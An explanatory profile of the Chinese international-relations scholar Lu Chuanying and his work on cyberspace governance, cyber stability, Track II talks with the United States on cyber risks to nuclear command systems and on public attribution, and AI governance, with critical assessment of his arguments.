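# Lu Chuanying on cyberspace governance, AI governance and US–China dialogue

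## Who is Lu Chuanying, and from what position does he write?

Lu Chuanying (鲁传颖) is a Chinese scholar of international relations. He writes about why states struggle to agree on rules for cyberspace, how the United States and China could keep a cyber incident from growing into a military crisis, and, since about 2023, the governance of artificial intelligence. He worked for years at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a foreign-policy think tank, and is now a professor and vice dean at Tongji University, also in Shanghai.

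The Chinese government says little in public about its own offensive cyber forces, so foreign readers tend to look to scholars like Lu, who publish in English and meet American counterparts. He has also done research for Chinese ministries. How much his texts reveal about official thinking depends on how close he is to decision-makers.

### Education and posts

Lu took his first degree in computer science, then a master's and a doctorate in international politics, according to *Lu Chuanying*, his profile at SIIS. He also studied at the centre that Johns Hopkins University and Nanjing University run together in Nanjing. His technical training still shows in his October 2025 article, *Security Dilemmas, Evolutionary Order of Cyberspace, and the Chinese Solution*. In it, he treats errors in software code, which no programmer can wholly avoid, as a bigger cause of insecurity than the unclear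 intentions of governments.

He was a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and at the University of Oxford. These were separate posts, although the Center for International Security and Strategy's biography, *LU Chuanying*, describes CSIS as if it were part of Oxford.

At SIIS he was a senior fellow and deputy director of the institute for public policy and innovation. He also led the SIIS research centre on cyberspace governance. SIIS called him the centre's secretary-general, while *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which Lu co-authored, lists him as its director. He edited the journal *Information Security and Communication Privacy* and sat on a China–EU working group on the digital economy and cybersecurity.

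The year he left SIIS is uncertain. CASSIS, the University of Bonn's security studies centre, where he was a visiting fellow, still listed him at SIIS when it last updated *Dr. Chuanying Lu* on 23 May 2023. By 20 November 2024, when the World Internet Conference opened in Wuzhen, China, he had moved to Tongji University, which reported that he attended as a professor and deputy director of its research base on cyberspace governance (Tongji University 2024). If the Bonn entry was current, he moved between those dates, in either 2023 or 2024. His old post of secretary-general has gone to a colleague (SIIS, *Feng Shuai*).

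Lu is a professor and vice dean at Tongji University's School of Politics and International Relations, according to his July 2026 byline. He is also a non-resident fellow of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS credits him with co-founding the Roundtable of Military Cyber Stability, an unofficial forum.

### How close he is to the state

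SIIS set up its cyberspace centre in December 2018 with the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army, Fudan, Nanjing and Xiamen universities, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and others. The centre says it "serves the highest levels of Chinese policymaking" on cyberspace administration and foreign relations, in a description that Levite and colleagues print at the front of their paper. The description also lists foreign partners as different as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Russian Academy of Military Sciences.

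That sentence calls for some caution, because think tanks have every reason to advertise their access, particularly to American readers who want to know whether anyone in Beijing will see the result. SIIS's *Center for International Cyberspace Governance* now describes the centre more modestly, as offering intellectual support to the cyberspace administration and to Chinese digital companies going abroad, and as helping Shanghai become a centre of science and technology. Lu's commissions are firmer evidence of access. SIIS credits him with contributing to research projects for the Foreign Ministry and for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

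His move to a university did not take him further from government. The CAC and the Education Ministry approved the Tongji research base in July 2018 as one of only ten in the country. According to Tongji University's *Tongji Base for Research on International Governance of Cyberspace* (2021), the base regularly sends newsletters to the CAC, provides written contributions when the General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee requests them, and cooperates with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. One of its research priorities is how to put "China-led rules for global cyberspace governance" into practice. The school it belongs to does similar work on a larger scale. According to Tongji University's *About Us*, the school produced more than 100 advisory reports for central, ministerial and Shanghai authorities between 2016 and May 2021, and these received more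 than 30 favourable comments from central leaders.

Both Tongji accounts date from 2021, before Lu arrived, so they describe the institution he joined but not his own part in it. A favourable comment from a leader also does not show that a policy changed. It remains unknown what Lu himself has told officials and whether they acted on it.

It would therefore be a mistake to treat Lu as either a Foreign Ministry spokesman or an independent critic. None of his published biographies lists a government post, and he signs his arguments as his own. But his employers get part of their income from official commissions, and what he leaves out can be as informative as what he includes. His October 2025 article on cyberspace names the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China, as major powers that have built up their military cyber capabilities. In the 2021 paper, Levite, Lu and their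 co-authors wrote plainly that both China and the United States had increased theirs.

### Different readers, different texts

Some of that contrast comes from the audience. Lu's short English commentaries appear on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, and most of them offer advice to both governments. After the hack of Sony Pictures, he called for more dialogue because each country was suspicious of the other's activities. Later in 2015, he wanted both countries to promise not to attack financial institutions. Some of the pieces summarised in China-US Focus' *Lu Chuanying* are sharper. In June 2021, he asked whether states need to collect intelligence through cyber operations at all, and warned that others would copy American behaviour if the major players hesitated to set limits.

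Lu writes in a different tone for Chinese newspapers. In July 2026 the Shanghai daily *Wen Hui Bao* published his two-paragraph commentary *中国为什么倡议成立世界人工智能合作组织？* ("Why has China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization?") (Lu, 2026). It contrasts a Chinese path of open-source, lightweight models with a Western one of closed systems, technological control and monopoly, and presents China's experience as an example for developing countries. It contains no advice to Washington and no criticism of Beijing. While in Chengdu that week for a seminar on public understanding of AI, Lu told a reporter that parents should improve their own AI literacy before teaching their children (四川观察 [Sichuan Observation], *同济大学鲁传颖回应提升公民AI素养*, 2026).

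Language alone does not explain the difference, though. Lu and Cai (2025) wrote *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* in Chinese for an academic journal, and they see considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, international standards and stopping the spread of AI weapons. The 2021 paper came out in both languages after the two teams had checked the translation word by word, so Chinese and American readers got the same text. A short newspaper piece supporting a government initiative is weak evidence of what Lu thinks about a hard question, and his longer academic articles are better evidence. The joint papers show what he was willing to put his name to alongside Americans, but their wording belongs to all the authors.

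### The terms he uses

Lu's work on cyberspace repeatedly discusses two models of governance. Under the *multilateral model*, states govern cyberspace or AI, chiefly through the United Nations, where only states vote in the General Assembly. Under the *multistakeholder model*, governments share the task with companies, technical bodies and civil society. Lu's examples of bodies that favour this model are the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names and internet addresses, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards. Engineers can help write those standards without representing a government.

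Real institutions often mix the two models. ICANN has an advisory committee of governments. The Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, admits companies and campaign groups, yet Lu classes it as multilateral. He also quotes a 2005 definition from a UN summit process, under which governments, the private sector and civil society develop the rules of the internet "in their respective roles". Supporters of either model can accept that wording because it leaves open how large each role should be.

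*Cyber sovereignty* is the principle that each state has authority over the networks and online activity in its territory. In Lu's account, the case for it is that cyberspace runs on equipment located inside states, so states have a duty to protect that equipment and a right to regulate what happens on it. He attributes the opposing view to the US government, which he says treats cyberspace as a global commons that, like the high seas, everyone depends on and no single country controls. The principle is broad enough to cover both censorship and defence against foreign intruders, and Western critics object mainly to the censorship.

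Lu often refers to two UN bodies. The *Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE) was a series of groups, first convened in 2004, in which experts from a limited number of countries discussed how states should behave in cyberspace. The *Open-Ended Working Group* (OEWG) took up the same subject but was open to every member state. A small group can bargain more easily, but countries outside it have less reason to feel bound by its conclusions.

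*Track II dialogue* means talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers of two countries, who have no authority to negotiate for their governments. The 2021 paper came from a four-year Track II project run by SIIS and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, with meetings in both countries and more than ten online seminars. The American side consulted a retired general and former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, and the Chinese side consulted scholars from the army's National Defense University. Both teams also sought advice from serving government experts. Sensitive scenarios were easier to discuss because the participants could not commit their governments to anything. They hoped that officials would later use the unclassified text as a basis for more discreet talks.

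### From cyber to AI, 2015–2026

Lu's early English commentaries are about cyber relations between Washington and Beijing. Between 2020 and 2022 he turned to longer works, several with co-authors, on cyber stability (keeping incidents in cyberspace from escalating into serious conflict) and the technology rivalry behind it. He began writing regularly about AI governance around 2023. His institute, SIIS, had already held a two-day symposium on AI and national security with a UN research institute on crime and justice, in the month the cyberspace centre opened (*International Symposium on "Artificial Intelligence--Reshaping National Security" held in Shanghai*, 2018). He still writes about both subjects, and his articles on cyberspace order and on US–China competition in AI both date from October 2025.

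The table gives a selection. The dates for 2020 to 2022 come mostly from CASSIS, and those of the commentaries from China-US Focus.

| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Commentary, China-US Focus | Dialogue after the Sony hack |
| December 2015 | Commentary, China-US Focus | A mutual promise to spare financial institutions |
| December 2017 | Commentary, China-US Focus | Managing cyber disputes under Trump |
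| March 2020 | "Forging Stability in Cyberspace", in the journal *Survival* | Cyber stability |
| 2020 | *China and Cybersecurity*, China Intercontinental Press | China and cybersecurity |
| January 2021 | "Managing U.S.-China Technological Decoupling", with Luyao Zhang | The deliberate reduction of technological and commercial ties |
| April 2021 | *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, by Levite and colleagues, Lu among them | Cyber threats to the systems through which states warn of attack and direct nuclear forces |
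| June–October 2021 | Three commentaries, China-US Focus | Cyber intelligence, trust in technology, the release of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou |
| 2022 | "Managing US-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution", with Carnegie co-authors | Governments' open statements about who carried out a cyber operation |
| October 2025 | Article in Chinese by Lu | The security dilemma, in which one state's defences look threatening to another, and the order of cyberspace |
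| October 2025 | Article in Chinese by Lu and Cai | US–China competition in AI |
| July 2026 | Commentary in Chinese by Lu | The World AI Cooperation Organization |

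## Why does he think rules for cyberspace keep failing, and what does he propose?

Lu gives his fullest answer in an October 2025 article on cyberspace order, reposted from issue 13 of that year's *Frontiers*, a Chinese academic journal. He argues that states cannot agree on rules because they do not trust one another, and that the way software works makes this distrust unusually hard to overcome. He proposes an order based on state sovereignty, in which companies and civil society take part under government guidance. The Chinese government already promotes this approach. The English version of the article is an unofficial translation, so its wording may not match the original exactly.

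### From faulty code to an arms race

The classic security dilemma arises because no authority stands above states and no state can be sure what its neighbours' weapons are for. Lu accepts this account but puts more weight on errors in code. He argues that once a system is large enough, later programmers no longer fully understand the original code. He cites unnamed observers who estimate one error in every ten lines, and points out that even Microsoft has to keep patching its operating systems.

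Attacks are also hard to measure. Arms controllers can often detect what a weapon is and where and when it was launched, but the effects of a cyberattack may become clear only afterwards and may surprise even the attacker. Lu's example is Mirai, malicious software that three students wrote to attack gaming servers and that ended up causing a long outage across the eastern United States. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, is harder still. Attackers can hide or deny their part, and almost no government admits to starting an operation against another state. Other countries then lack the evidence to pressure the culprit, and nobody can enforce the rules.

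Lu also thinks that attack costs far less than defence. His evidence is Stuxnet, the malicious software that hit Iran's nuclear facilities. Stuxnet shows that a determined attacker can reach a well-guarded target, but not that doing so was cheap, and Lu gives no costs for either side. If only a few rich states can mount such an operation, other states have less reason to favour offence.

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to the manufacturer, which makes everybody safer, or keep it secret for an attack. Others cannot see which it has done, so distrust grows. The security dilemma comes from this distrust as well as from the flaws themselves. People have also proposed rules against deliberately planting flaws, a closely related problem. *A Chinese Perspective on the Future of Cyberspace* (Xu, 2021) recounts Microsoft's 2014 proposal that states should not insert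 vulnerabilities or backdoors at all. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which drafted norms for both states and companies, proposed a weaker rule that nobody should tamper with products in development or production if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. Lu discusses neither proposal, although both are relevant to the cause he considers most important.

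Lu argues that governments build offensive forces once defence alone looks hopeless. He cites Russia's information security doctrine and the United States, which raised Cyber Command to a full combatant command, announced strategies of "defend forward" and "persistent engagement", and dropped earlier administrative limits on operations. Governments also tighten control over data and networks at home, and the internet starts to split into separate regions. His examples are Russia's tests of disconnecting from the global web, the European Union's data protection law, and American decoupling from China. Few cyber operations are serious enough to count legally as armed conflict, so international law does little to restrain them. Small operations become routine, and each one carries some risk of miscalculation.

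Most of this explanation is structural, meaning that rules can fail without anyone being malicious. But Lu also blames American hegemonism. He accuses Washington of a double standard because it calls cyberspace a global commons while strictly protecting its own part of it. If the problem is structural, China needs to offer as much reassurance as any other country, but if Washington is the cause, only Washington has to change. Lu never chooses between the two explanations, though his proposals lean towards the second.

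### The 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency

His clearest example of miscalculation is an operation during the 2018 US midterm elections. As Lu tells it, the United States attacked the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation it suspected of interfering in its elections, and forced it offline for a day. Washington saw this short disruption as a way to deter Moscow from further meddling without doing much lasting damage.

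Moscow could see that a foreign power was disabling an organisation in Russia, but it had no agreed way to tell whether this was a warning or the start of a larger campaign. Lu thinks Russia might have treated the attack as an "act of war" and responded more drastically. American officials, who believed they had only sent a warning, would then presumably have seen Russia's response as the real escalation and felt obliged to respond to it.

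This shows that escalation was possible, but Lu reports no Russian retaliation and gives no evidence of how Moscow understood the operation. The United States attacked on purpose and hoped Moscow would understand why. That makes this a signalling problem rather than a security dilemma in the strict sense, where one state strengthens its defences and another sees a threat. Agreed thresholds might help with signalling even between governments that dislike each other.

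Those thresholds are far from being met. In *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, Khotcholava (2026) counts only 37 states that have published a position on international law in cyberspace, fewer than one in five UN members.

### Did a new forum at the United Nations make no difference?

According to Lu, several sessions of the GGE ended without consensus, and critics questioned whether such a small group could represent everyone. The United States and Russia disagreed about how international law applies, what states are responsible for, and which countermeasures a wronged state may take. The translation calls the resulting fear of treaties "pactophobia". The 2016–2017 group then broke down, which Lu attributes to the US–Russian conflict over "hacker interference in elections".

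The General Assembly responded by creating the OEWG, which later replaced the GGE. Lu thinks the change did nothing to make the process more effective, because the states still mistrusted each other. He had made a similar argument in a July 2021 commentary on US–China technology relations, where he called trust the basis of any cooperative relationship and said concrete initiatives were "incredibly difficult to implement" without it.

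The UN's record is better than he suggests. The first OEWG published its final report in March 2021. Xu notes that two months later the GGE, which had failed in 2017, adopted its own consensus report. The United States and Russia probably had not learned to trust each other in the meantime.

A second OEWG achieved more. The General Assembly set it up on 31 December 2020, and it held eleven substantive sessions under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. States agreed by consensus on three annual progress reports and, on 11 July 2025, a final report. They also created a global directory of government contact points. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the directory as an innovation. It is a modest start on the prompt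 information exchange and crisis notification that Lu calls for elsewhere in his article to keep cyber conflicts from spilling over into the physical world.

In the final report, states also agreed to set up a permanent Global Mechanism, ending what the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls an era of temporary UN bodies on the subject. The mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York on 20–24 July 2026. Delegates adopted the agenda without objection, according to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. They discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with less capacity. It is too early to judge the new body after one week of meetings.

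Lu may well have finished writing before the July 2025 agreement, since the latest event he gives a date for is from December 2024. But he leaves out the 2021 reports, which were already four years old.

His argument is stronger if the agreements are judged by what they require of anyone. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, calls the 2025 consensus a significant breakthrough but adds that meaningful language on implementing the norms was "watered down". The campaign group Global Partners Digital, in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), also has serious concerns about what was given up to reach consensus. At the closing session Gafoor urged delegates not to seek perfection at the expense of agreement, according to Digital Watch, which covers digital diplomacy. That is sensible advice from a chair who needs every state to agree,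 but it also gives the most reluctant governments a great deal of influence over the text.

Mistrust therefore seems to limit what states will commit to more than whether they can agree at all. States have gone further on narrower subjects. In September 2015 China and the United States reached an understanding that their military and intelligence agencies would not steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. China and Britain, the Group of 20 and others later adopted the same norm. Xu says it appeals to states because it protects companies without weakening either side's spies. Lu himself praises the UN Convention against Cybercrime of December 2024 as the first legally binding global agreement on the subject, and it also deals with criminals rather than armies. Governments that distrust each other can apparently agree on rules that mostly leave their soldiers and intelligence officers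 alone, but the dangerous cases are mostly the work of those same soldiers and officers.

### Are the two models of governance converging?

Lu thinks the rules are failing, but he is hopeful about the dispute between the multilateral and multistakeholder models. In his account, supporters of each have learned from years of friction that neither fully describes cyberspace. Developing countries are coming to accept the multistakeholder model as long as it gives governments a reasonable role, while developed countries increasingly acknowledge that governments and intergovernmental bodies have a role. He draws on the American political scientist Joseph Nye, who sees cyberspace as a collection of separate governance arrangements, with different actors leading on different issues. Neither model would then have to prevail over the other, and engineers could keep writing technical standards while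 diplomats negotiate about military operations.

Lu's main evidence is the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched at the 2018 Internet Governance Forum. Lu reads it as a compromise between the multistakeholder tradition and state sovereignty, because it strongly affirms that the UN Charter and other international law apply online. Xu adds that its nine principles refer to many of the Global Commission's norms.

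China was less receptive to the Commission's norm against interfering with the "public core" of the internet, meaning its main protocols and infrastructure. During the first OEWG, China commented that the concept "has not gained global consensus yet". Xu, writing in a personal capacity in the Commission's own paper series, thought China ought to welcome the norm. It might reassure the many non-Western countries that worry someone could remove their national domain, such as .cn, from the internet.

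As further evidence, Lu writes that ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee is getting more attention and that more companies, campaign groups and academics are joining consultations at the UN. But more attention doesn't mean the committee has more influence, and he gives no case in which it changed a decision at ICANN.

The UN example has a similar weakness. Before the July 2026 plenary, civil society groups could speak to the chair of the Global Mechanism in an informal online dialogue. The Association for Progressive Communications delivered a shortened version of its statement there (APC (2026) published the full text). The plenary also set aside time for a dialogue with such groups. Even so, UNIDIR (2026) describes the Mechanism as a forum for "State-led discussions". It is worthwhile for outsiders to be heard, but states still make the decisions, and supporters of the multistakeholder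 model have generally wanted more than a hearing.

In an article for China-US Focus, some of Lu's former colleagues at SIIS described the opposite trend, with fragmentation, factionalism and ideological rivalry in cyberspace governance intensifying since 2020, and thought the outlook bleak. Lu would probably reply that convergence and fragmentation are both happening, since he too describes networks splitting apart. His optimism is about ideas and institutions. Experts can borrow from each other's models while their governments separate the cables and the data, but then the convergence matters less than he suggests.

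### Are diplomatic crises becoming rarer?

Lu believes that cyber incidents are causing steadily fewer diplomatic crises even as the security risks grow, and he uses convergence to explain this. If he is right, states are learning to tolerate cyber operations, and the case for urgent new rules is weaker than the first half of his article implies.

He does not count the crises, specify a period or define a crisis. The major incidents he names, including Stuxnet, the Sony hack, WannaCry and the 2018 operation, all date from 2018 or earlier, so they cannot show a trend up to 2025. He also complains that some countries often respond to cyber conflicts with unilateral sanctions, which many people would count as diplomatic crises. In the same article, he writes that the possibility of escalation is rising continuously. Both claims could be true, because crises could become rarer but more dangerous.

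Even a real decline would not prove his explanation. Governments may have got used to intrusions and stopped protesting each one, without moving closer to agreement on how to govern the internet. One way to find out would be to count expelled diplomats, sanctions and suspended talks each year and compare them with the number of known incidents. Without such a comparison, the claim is an informed impression.

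### An order founded on sovereignty

Lu wants to organise cyberspace around a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", an idea Xi Jinping proposed in December 2015. Xinhua, the state news agency, was still presenting it in November 2026 as the guide for China's internet diplomacy. Lu sets out its four principles: respect for cyber sovereignty, peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. He calls respect for sovereignty the premise and foundation of the idea, because it gives every country equal standing.

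Some of his practical suggestions follow from his diagnosis. He wants trust mechanisms and crisis warnings through the UN and regional bodies. He also wants more training for developing countries because, he argues, weaknesses in their systems spread to everyone else's. He reports that China's national computer emergency team has cooperative relationships with 274 such teams in 81 countries. This kind of cooperation may be the most useful item on his list, since technicians can fix a shared problem without first agreeing about international law. Much of the rest lists Chinese achievements, from Alipay's spread abroad to fibre-optic cable in Africa. These may be good for development, but it is hard to see how they would make Washington or Moscow less suspicious.

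The larger problem with the article is that Lu blames the splitting of the internet on data localisation and stronger sovereign jurisdiction over networks, yet makes sovereignty the foundation of his remedy. His examples of fragmentation come from Russia, the EU and the United States. He does not mention the Great Firewall, China's own system for filtering foreign content, which Xu dates to 2003.

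Lu tries to join the two halves with the formula "government guidance and multi-party participation". A supporter of the multistakeholder model could fairly answer that this is still the multilateral model, because governments stay in charge and others only take part. Lu also concludes that global governance by many stakeholders "transcends the traditional sovereign state governance model", which does not fit easily with his premise of sovereignty.

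Lu could make a better argument for his proposal. If sovereignty covers networks, breaking into another country's networks violates it, whoever does so. Applied equally, this principle would count against both the American operation of 2018 and Chinese espionage. It also has an audience beyond Beijing. In its report on the July 2026 plenary, the Russian daily Kommersant emphasized the danger of states using digital technology to undermine each other's sovereignty and interfere in each other's internal affairs.

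Critics doubt that China would apply cyber sovereignty equally. Their doubts concern practice, the "realization" in the title of Creemers (2020), *China's conception of cyber sovereignty: rhetoric and realization*. China's cyber diplomacy mainly serves economic development and political stability at home, and a principle that protects domestic control does not oblige a government to show restraint abroad.

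*A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order*, an American analysis of Chinese military writing published by the Jamestown Foundation, finds that some Chinese military writers favour more cooperation, but many distrust Western attempts to write rules for cyber conflict and see them as a way to lock in American dominance. It concludes that this distrust makes the Chinese military less willing to accept limits on its own operations. Lu does not name any operation that China would give up, so an American official could accept everything he writes about sovereignty and still not know whether Chinese forces would leave a foreign power grid alone.

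## What has he contributed to unofficial US–China talks on cyber, nuclear and AI risk?

In his work with Americans, Lu has been more specific about what states should not interfere with. From 2017 to 2021 he was on the Chinese team of the Carnegie–SIIS project on cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications (*NC3*), which includes early-warning systems. A second project, published in 2022, dealt with *public attribution*, or openly naming the culprits behind cyberattacks. He has since taken up AI, but his part in the AI talks is harder to trace.

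### How spying could look like preparation for nuclear war

Levite and colleagues did not know whether they could usefully discuss such a sensitive subject outside government, so they first made sure that both governments would welcome the research, though neither had to endorse the results. The teams met in person six times between March 2017 and November 2019, including five times in China. The China-United States Exchange Foundation helped pay for SIIS's work, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the American side.

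Working only from public sources, they picked out four kinds of dangerous situation:

1. One state spies inside the core of the other's NC3.
2. It spies on a system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, or on something NC3 depends on, such as a power supply, perhaps without knowing about the nuclear connection.
3. It attacks such a system to weaken conventional forces, and the victim thinks its nuclear forces are the target.
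4. A government that already fears for its NC3 mistakes a malfunction or a human error for a cyberattack.

Spying on a shared system could lead to a nuclear war that nobody wants. Suppose the two countries are close to fighting over disputed territory, and American operators break into the network that directs China's conventional missiles to find out whether a launch is coming. China may use the same network for its nuclear missiles, which the operators may not realise. Chinese technicians then find the intruder. Spying and sabotage need much the same access ("when you are in, you are in", as one veteran operator put it), so the technicians cannot easily tell what the intruder is there for.

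A crisis may not leave time for a proper investigation. Chinese officials already suspect that Washington wants to be able to destroy their smaller nuclear force before they can use it, so they have reason to see the intrusion as the first step in such a strike. They might raise the alert level of their nuclear forces, or allow local commanders to launch if communications fail. Washington could see those precautions as preparations for a nuclear attack.

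Chinese spying could lead to the same mistake. Chinese participants believed Americans understood that China's arsenal was too small for a disarming first strike, so Chinese operators may underestimate how alarming their presence in an American system would be.

Each step is plausible, but Levite and colleagues give no example of the whole sequence happening and no estimate of its likelihood. They have better evidence that a third country could trigger it by posing as China or the United States. Russian hackers reportedly took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries. The malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces that pointed to North Korea.

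### Each side preferred the promise that would bind the other

The teams recommended five kinds of oversight for cyber operations. National leaders would consider how others might react if they discovered the operation. Technical staff would assess whether the tool would have unintended effects and whether someone could reuse it against other targets, including at home. Commanders would check that they had control throughout the chain of command. Intelligence officials would weigh the risk of losing sources. Lawyers would review both the tool and the operation.

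Either country could adopt all of this alone and in secret, which probably makes it the most practical proposal in the paper. But secret checks don't reassure a foreign government, so the teams also wanted each side to tell the other, in general terms, what checks it had. American experts particularly wanted to know this about China, where they feared that cyber operators had a lot of freedom and little oversight from top leaders.

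They also discussed four mutual restraints:

- staying out of core NC3
- requiring the leaders who would authorise nuclear use to approve any deliberate attack on NC3
- sparing the satellites that NC3 relies on
- controlling third parties, including hackers on a country's own territory

A pledge to stay out of core NC3 might require a state to reveal which systems it considers core. To avoid this, the teams suggested that a country that found an intruder should tell the government it suspected, which would then withdraw or explain itself. That would be awkward for Beijing, which at the time refused to discuss offensive cyber capabilities.

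Chinese participants generally welcomed the pledge. They thought the United States was able and willing to penetrate Chinese systems, and that a promise not to would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and keep them on higher alert. Most of the Americans found the pledge inadvisable or impractical. They assumed China would start any war and didn't want to give up a means of preventing escalation. They also doubted China would keep its word, and neither side had a good way to check whether the other was complying.

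The Americans stressed the shared interest in controlling third parties and said that Washington would see Chinese action as a meaningful gesture. This time it was the Chinese experts who doubted that such commitments were feasible in the political climate of the time.

Chinese participants also said that China probably could not mount an equally effective attack on American NC3. If so, the pledge they favoured would have required China to give up little, and their support for it is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. The Americans were asking China to police hackers without limiting their own options.

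All the participants agreed that the two governments should quickly start talks on cyber risks to NC3, although the Chinese side worried that the stronger country would gain more from the talks. Chinese experts wanted trust before concrete measures, as Lu did in his July 2021 commentary, while the Americans thought trust developed through concrete measures. Yet much of the paper Lu co-signed consists of steps the two governments could take without trusting each other.

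### What he asked for in his commentaries

In a December 2015 commentary, Lu proposed that China and the United States promise not to attack each other's financial institutions. He also wanted the two governments to share information about third parties threatening the financial sector, and to encourage banks to adopt the strictest security rules. A promise to spare financial institutions is easier to make than a promise not to spy on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Neither country gains much from wrecking a banking system that both depend on, but spying on NC3 can provide warning of a nuclear attack.

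Lu's June 2021 commentary questioned cyber intelligence itself, going further than the NC3 paper had two months earlier. His October 2021 piece was aimed more at Washington. Canada had just released Huawei's Meng Wanzhou, and Lu saw a chance to restore trust in science and technology, which a new crackdown on China would spoil. By July 2022 he was asking for "finite, feasible goals" for dialogue on what he considered one of the most controversial issues in the relationship, presumably cybersecurity. This modest request was closer to the approach of the joint papers.

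Lu's work with the Roundtable of Military Cyber Stability, which he co-founded, is harder to assess because the only evidence is its name and a line in a biography. The name suggests that it dealt with the same dangers between armed forces, but neither source shows who took part or what they agreed on.

### Should governments name the hackers?

Public accusations had already helped end one official channel, a cyber working group that the two countries set up in 2013. It collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014. Participants in the second Carnegie–SIIS project discussed this problem by video over more than six months. The project produced *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), whose six chapters represent only their authors' views. Lu's chapter is therefore better evidence of what he thinks than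 anything in the 2021 paper.

He argues that Beijing can't tell whether American accusations are meant to establish rules, prepare for sanctions and indictments, or serve domestic politics, and he thinks these purposes conflict. The United States charges Chinese officers with spying under its own criminal law but has never renounced cyber intelligence. It also withholds evidence to protect its sources, and the accused cannot cross-examine anyone.

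Lu is harsher about private accusers, saying that security companies exaggerate threats to sell their services. He also cites a 2018 Bloomberg article alleging that China had planted spyware in Supermicro's products, a claim Apple told Congress was false. He wants Washington to "guide and limit" unofficial accusations, but the US government has little power to do that to newspapers, and Lu does not explain how it would.

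Some of his concessions weaken his case. He accepts that a government will probably deny spying however good the evidence is, so better evidence would mainly help to persuade other countries. He also writes that some accused states deny everything but quietly stop the operation, which means public attribution worked in those cases.

Jon Bateman of Carnegie addresses many of the same complaints in his own chapter. He found no public attribution by the US government that later proved wrong, though he notes that only classified information could settle whether officials had described their intelligence accurately. Lu's counterexample is the 2020 election, when American intelligence warned of possible Chinese interference and, according to Lu, later retracted the claim. Bateman partly agrees, saying the Trump administration implied that China criticized American policy to stop the president's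 re-election, although intelligence analysts had concluded otherwise. But he treats this as a misleading account of something China did in public, rather than a false accusation of hacking.

Bateman gives Lu more support on double standards. Washington often calls an operation "irresponsible" without saying which rule it broke, and he thinks one reason may be that the United States wants to keep conducting similar operations. When hackers stole US government personnel records, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

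Bateman thinks it is still unclear whether public attribution works as a deterrent. The best-known test is the 2015 understanding on commercial espionage. Chinese activity reportedly fell afterwards but later returned to its previous level. Xu Manshu, a member of the Chinese team, credits the deal to direct diplomacy between the two leaders and their envoys. But the indictments came first, so they may have helped persuade Beijing to negotiate.

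Ariel Levite and June Lee explain in another chapter why American accusations look inconsistent. Officials first have to decide whether a fault was malicious, what the attacker wanted, who was behind it and how serious it was. Then they must consider their sources, the likely reaction and domestic politics. Levite and Lee do not expect this to produce a consistent policy. They also argue that a government which closely monitors its population, yet repeatedly ignores warnings about hackers on its territory, is probably at least tolerating them. In their view, officials who want to make an accusation public will do so unless someone offers a credible alternative.

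In their joint conclusion, Lu and George Perkovich of Carnegie proposed a procedure for handling accusations between governments. The accusing government would first complain privately. The suspected government would investigate, report back and take steps to prevent a repeat. If it showed no goodwill within a set time, it "should not be surprised" when the accuser went public.

Lu's chapter asks for a "buffer period" before public accusations, and the collection's conclusion adopts the idea with a condition that protects the American side. This is probably the best evidence of what Lu himself brought to the talks, though he was not the idea's only source. Another chapter recommends private channels modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

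He had less success with his more ambitious proposal for a United Nations attribution body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The joint conclusion instead stresses how hard it would be to create a formal mechanism when states will not reveal their intelligence sources.

Lu and Perkovich's other joint recommendations are mostly modest. They wanted accusers to say which law, norm or agreement the other side broke, and Washington to stop moralising about spying that it does too. They also wanted cyber operators to help write norms for careful spying, so that their tools do not spread or leave openings for criminals. They suggested that the two countries start with ransomware, which harms both and causes little friction between them. The participants found the conclusion broadly acceptable but did not negotiate every word, so it binds them less closely than the 2021 paper.

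### From nuclear systems to AI

In 2021, Lu and his six co-authors from the two teams were already warning that AI in early-warning and command systems could make those systems harder for their operators to understand and increase the risk of false alarms. They added that a government that lost confidence in its NC3 might hand more of the analysis to AI, which could make matters worse. They cited "Dead Hand", a Soviet-era system designed to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances, as an example of how a measure meant to make a deterrent more robust can add to the danger.

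The main unofficial AI talks Lu is linked to are between Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The two have held 14 rounds since October 2019 and published an interim report, and each has produced three studies of AI terms. Shared definitions are useful because negotiators who mean different things by "human control" could agree to the same text and still disagree about what it requires.

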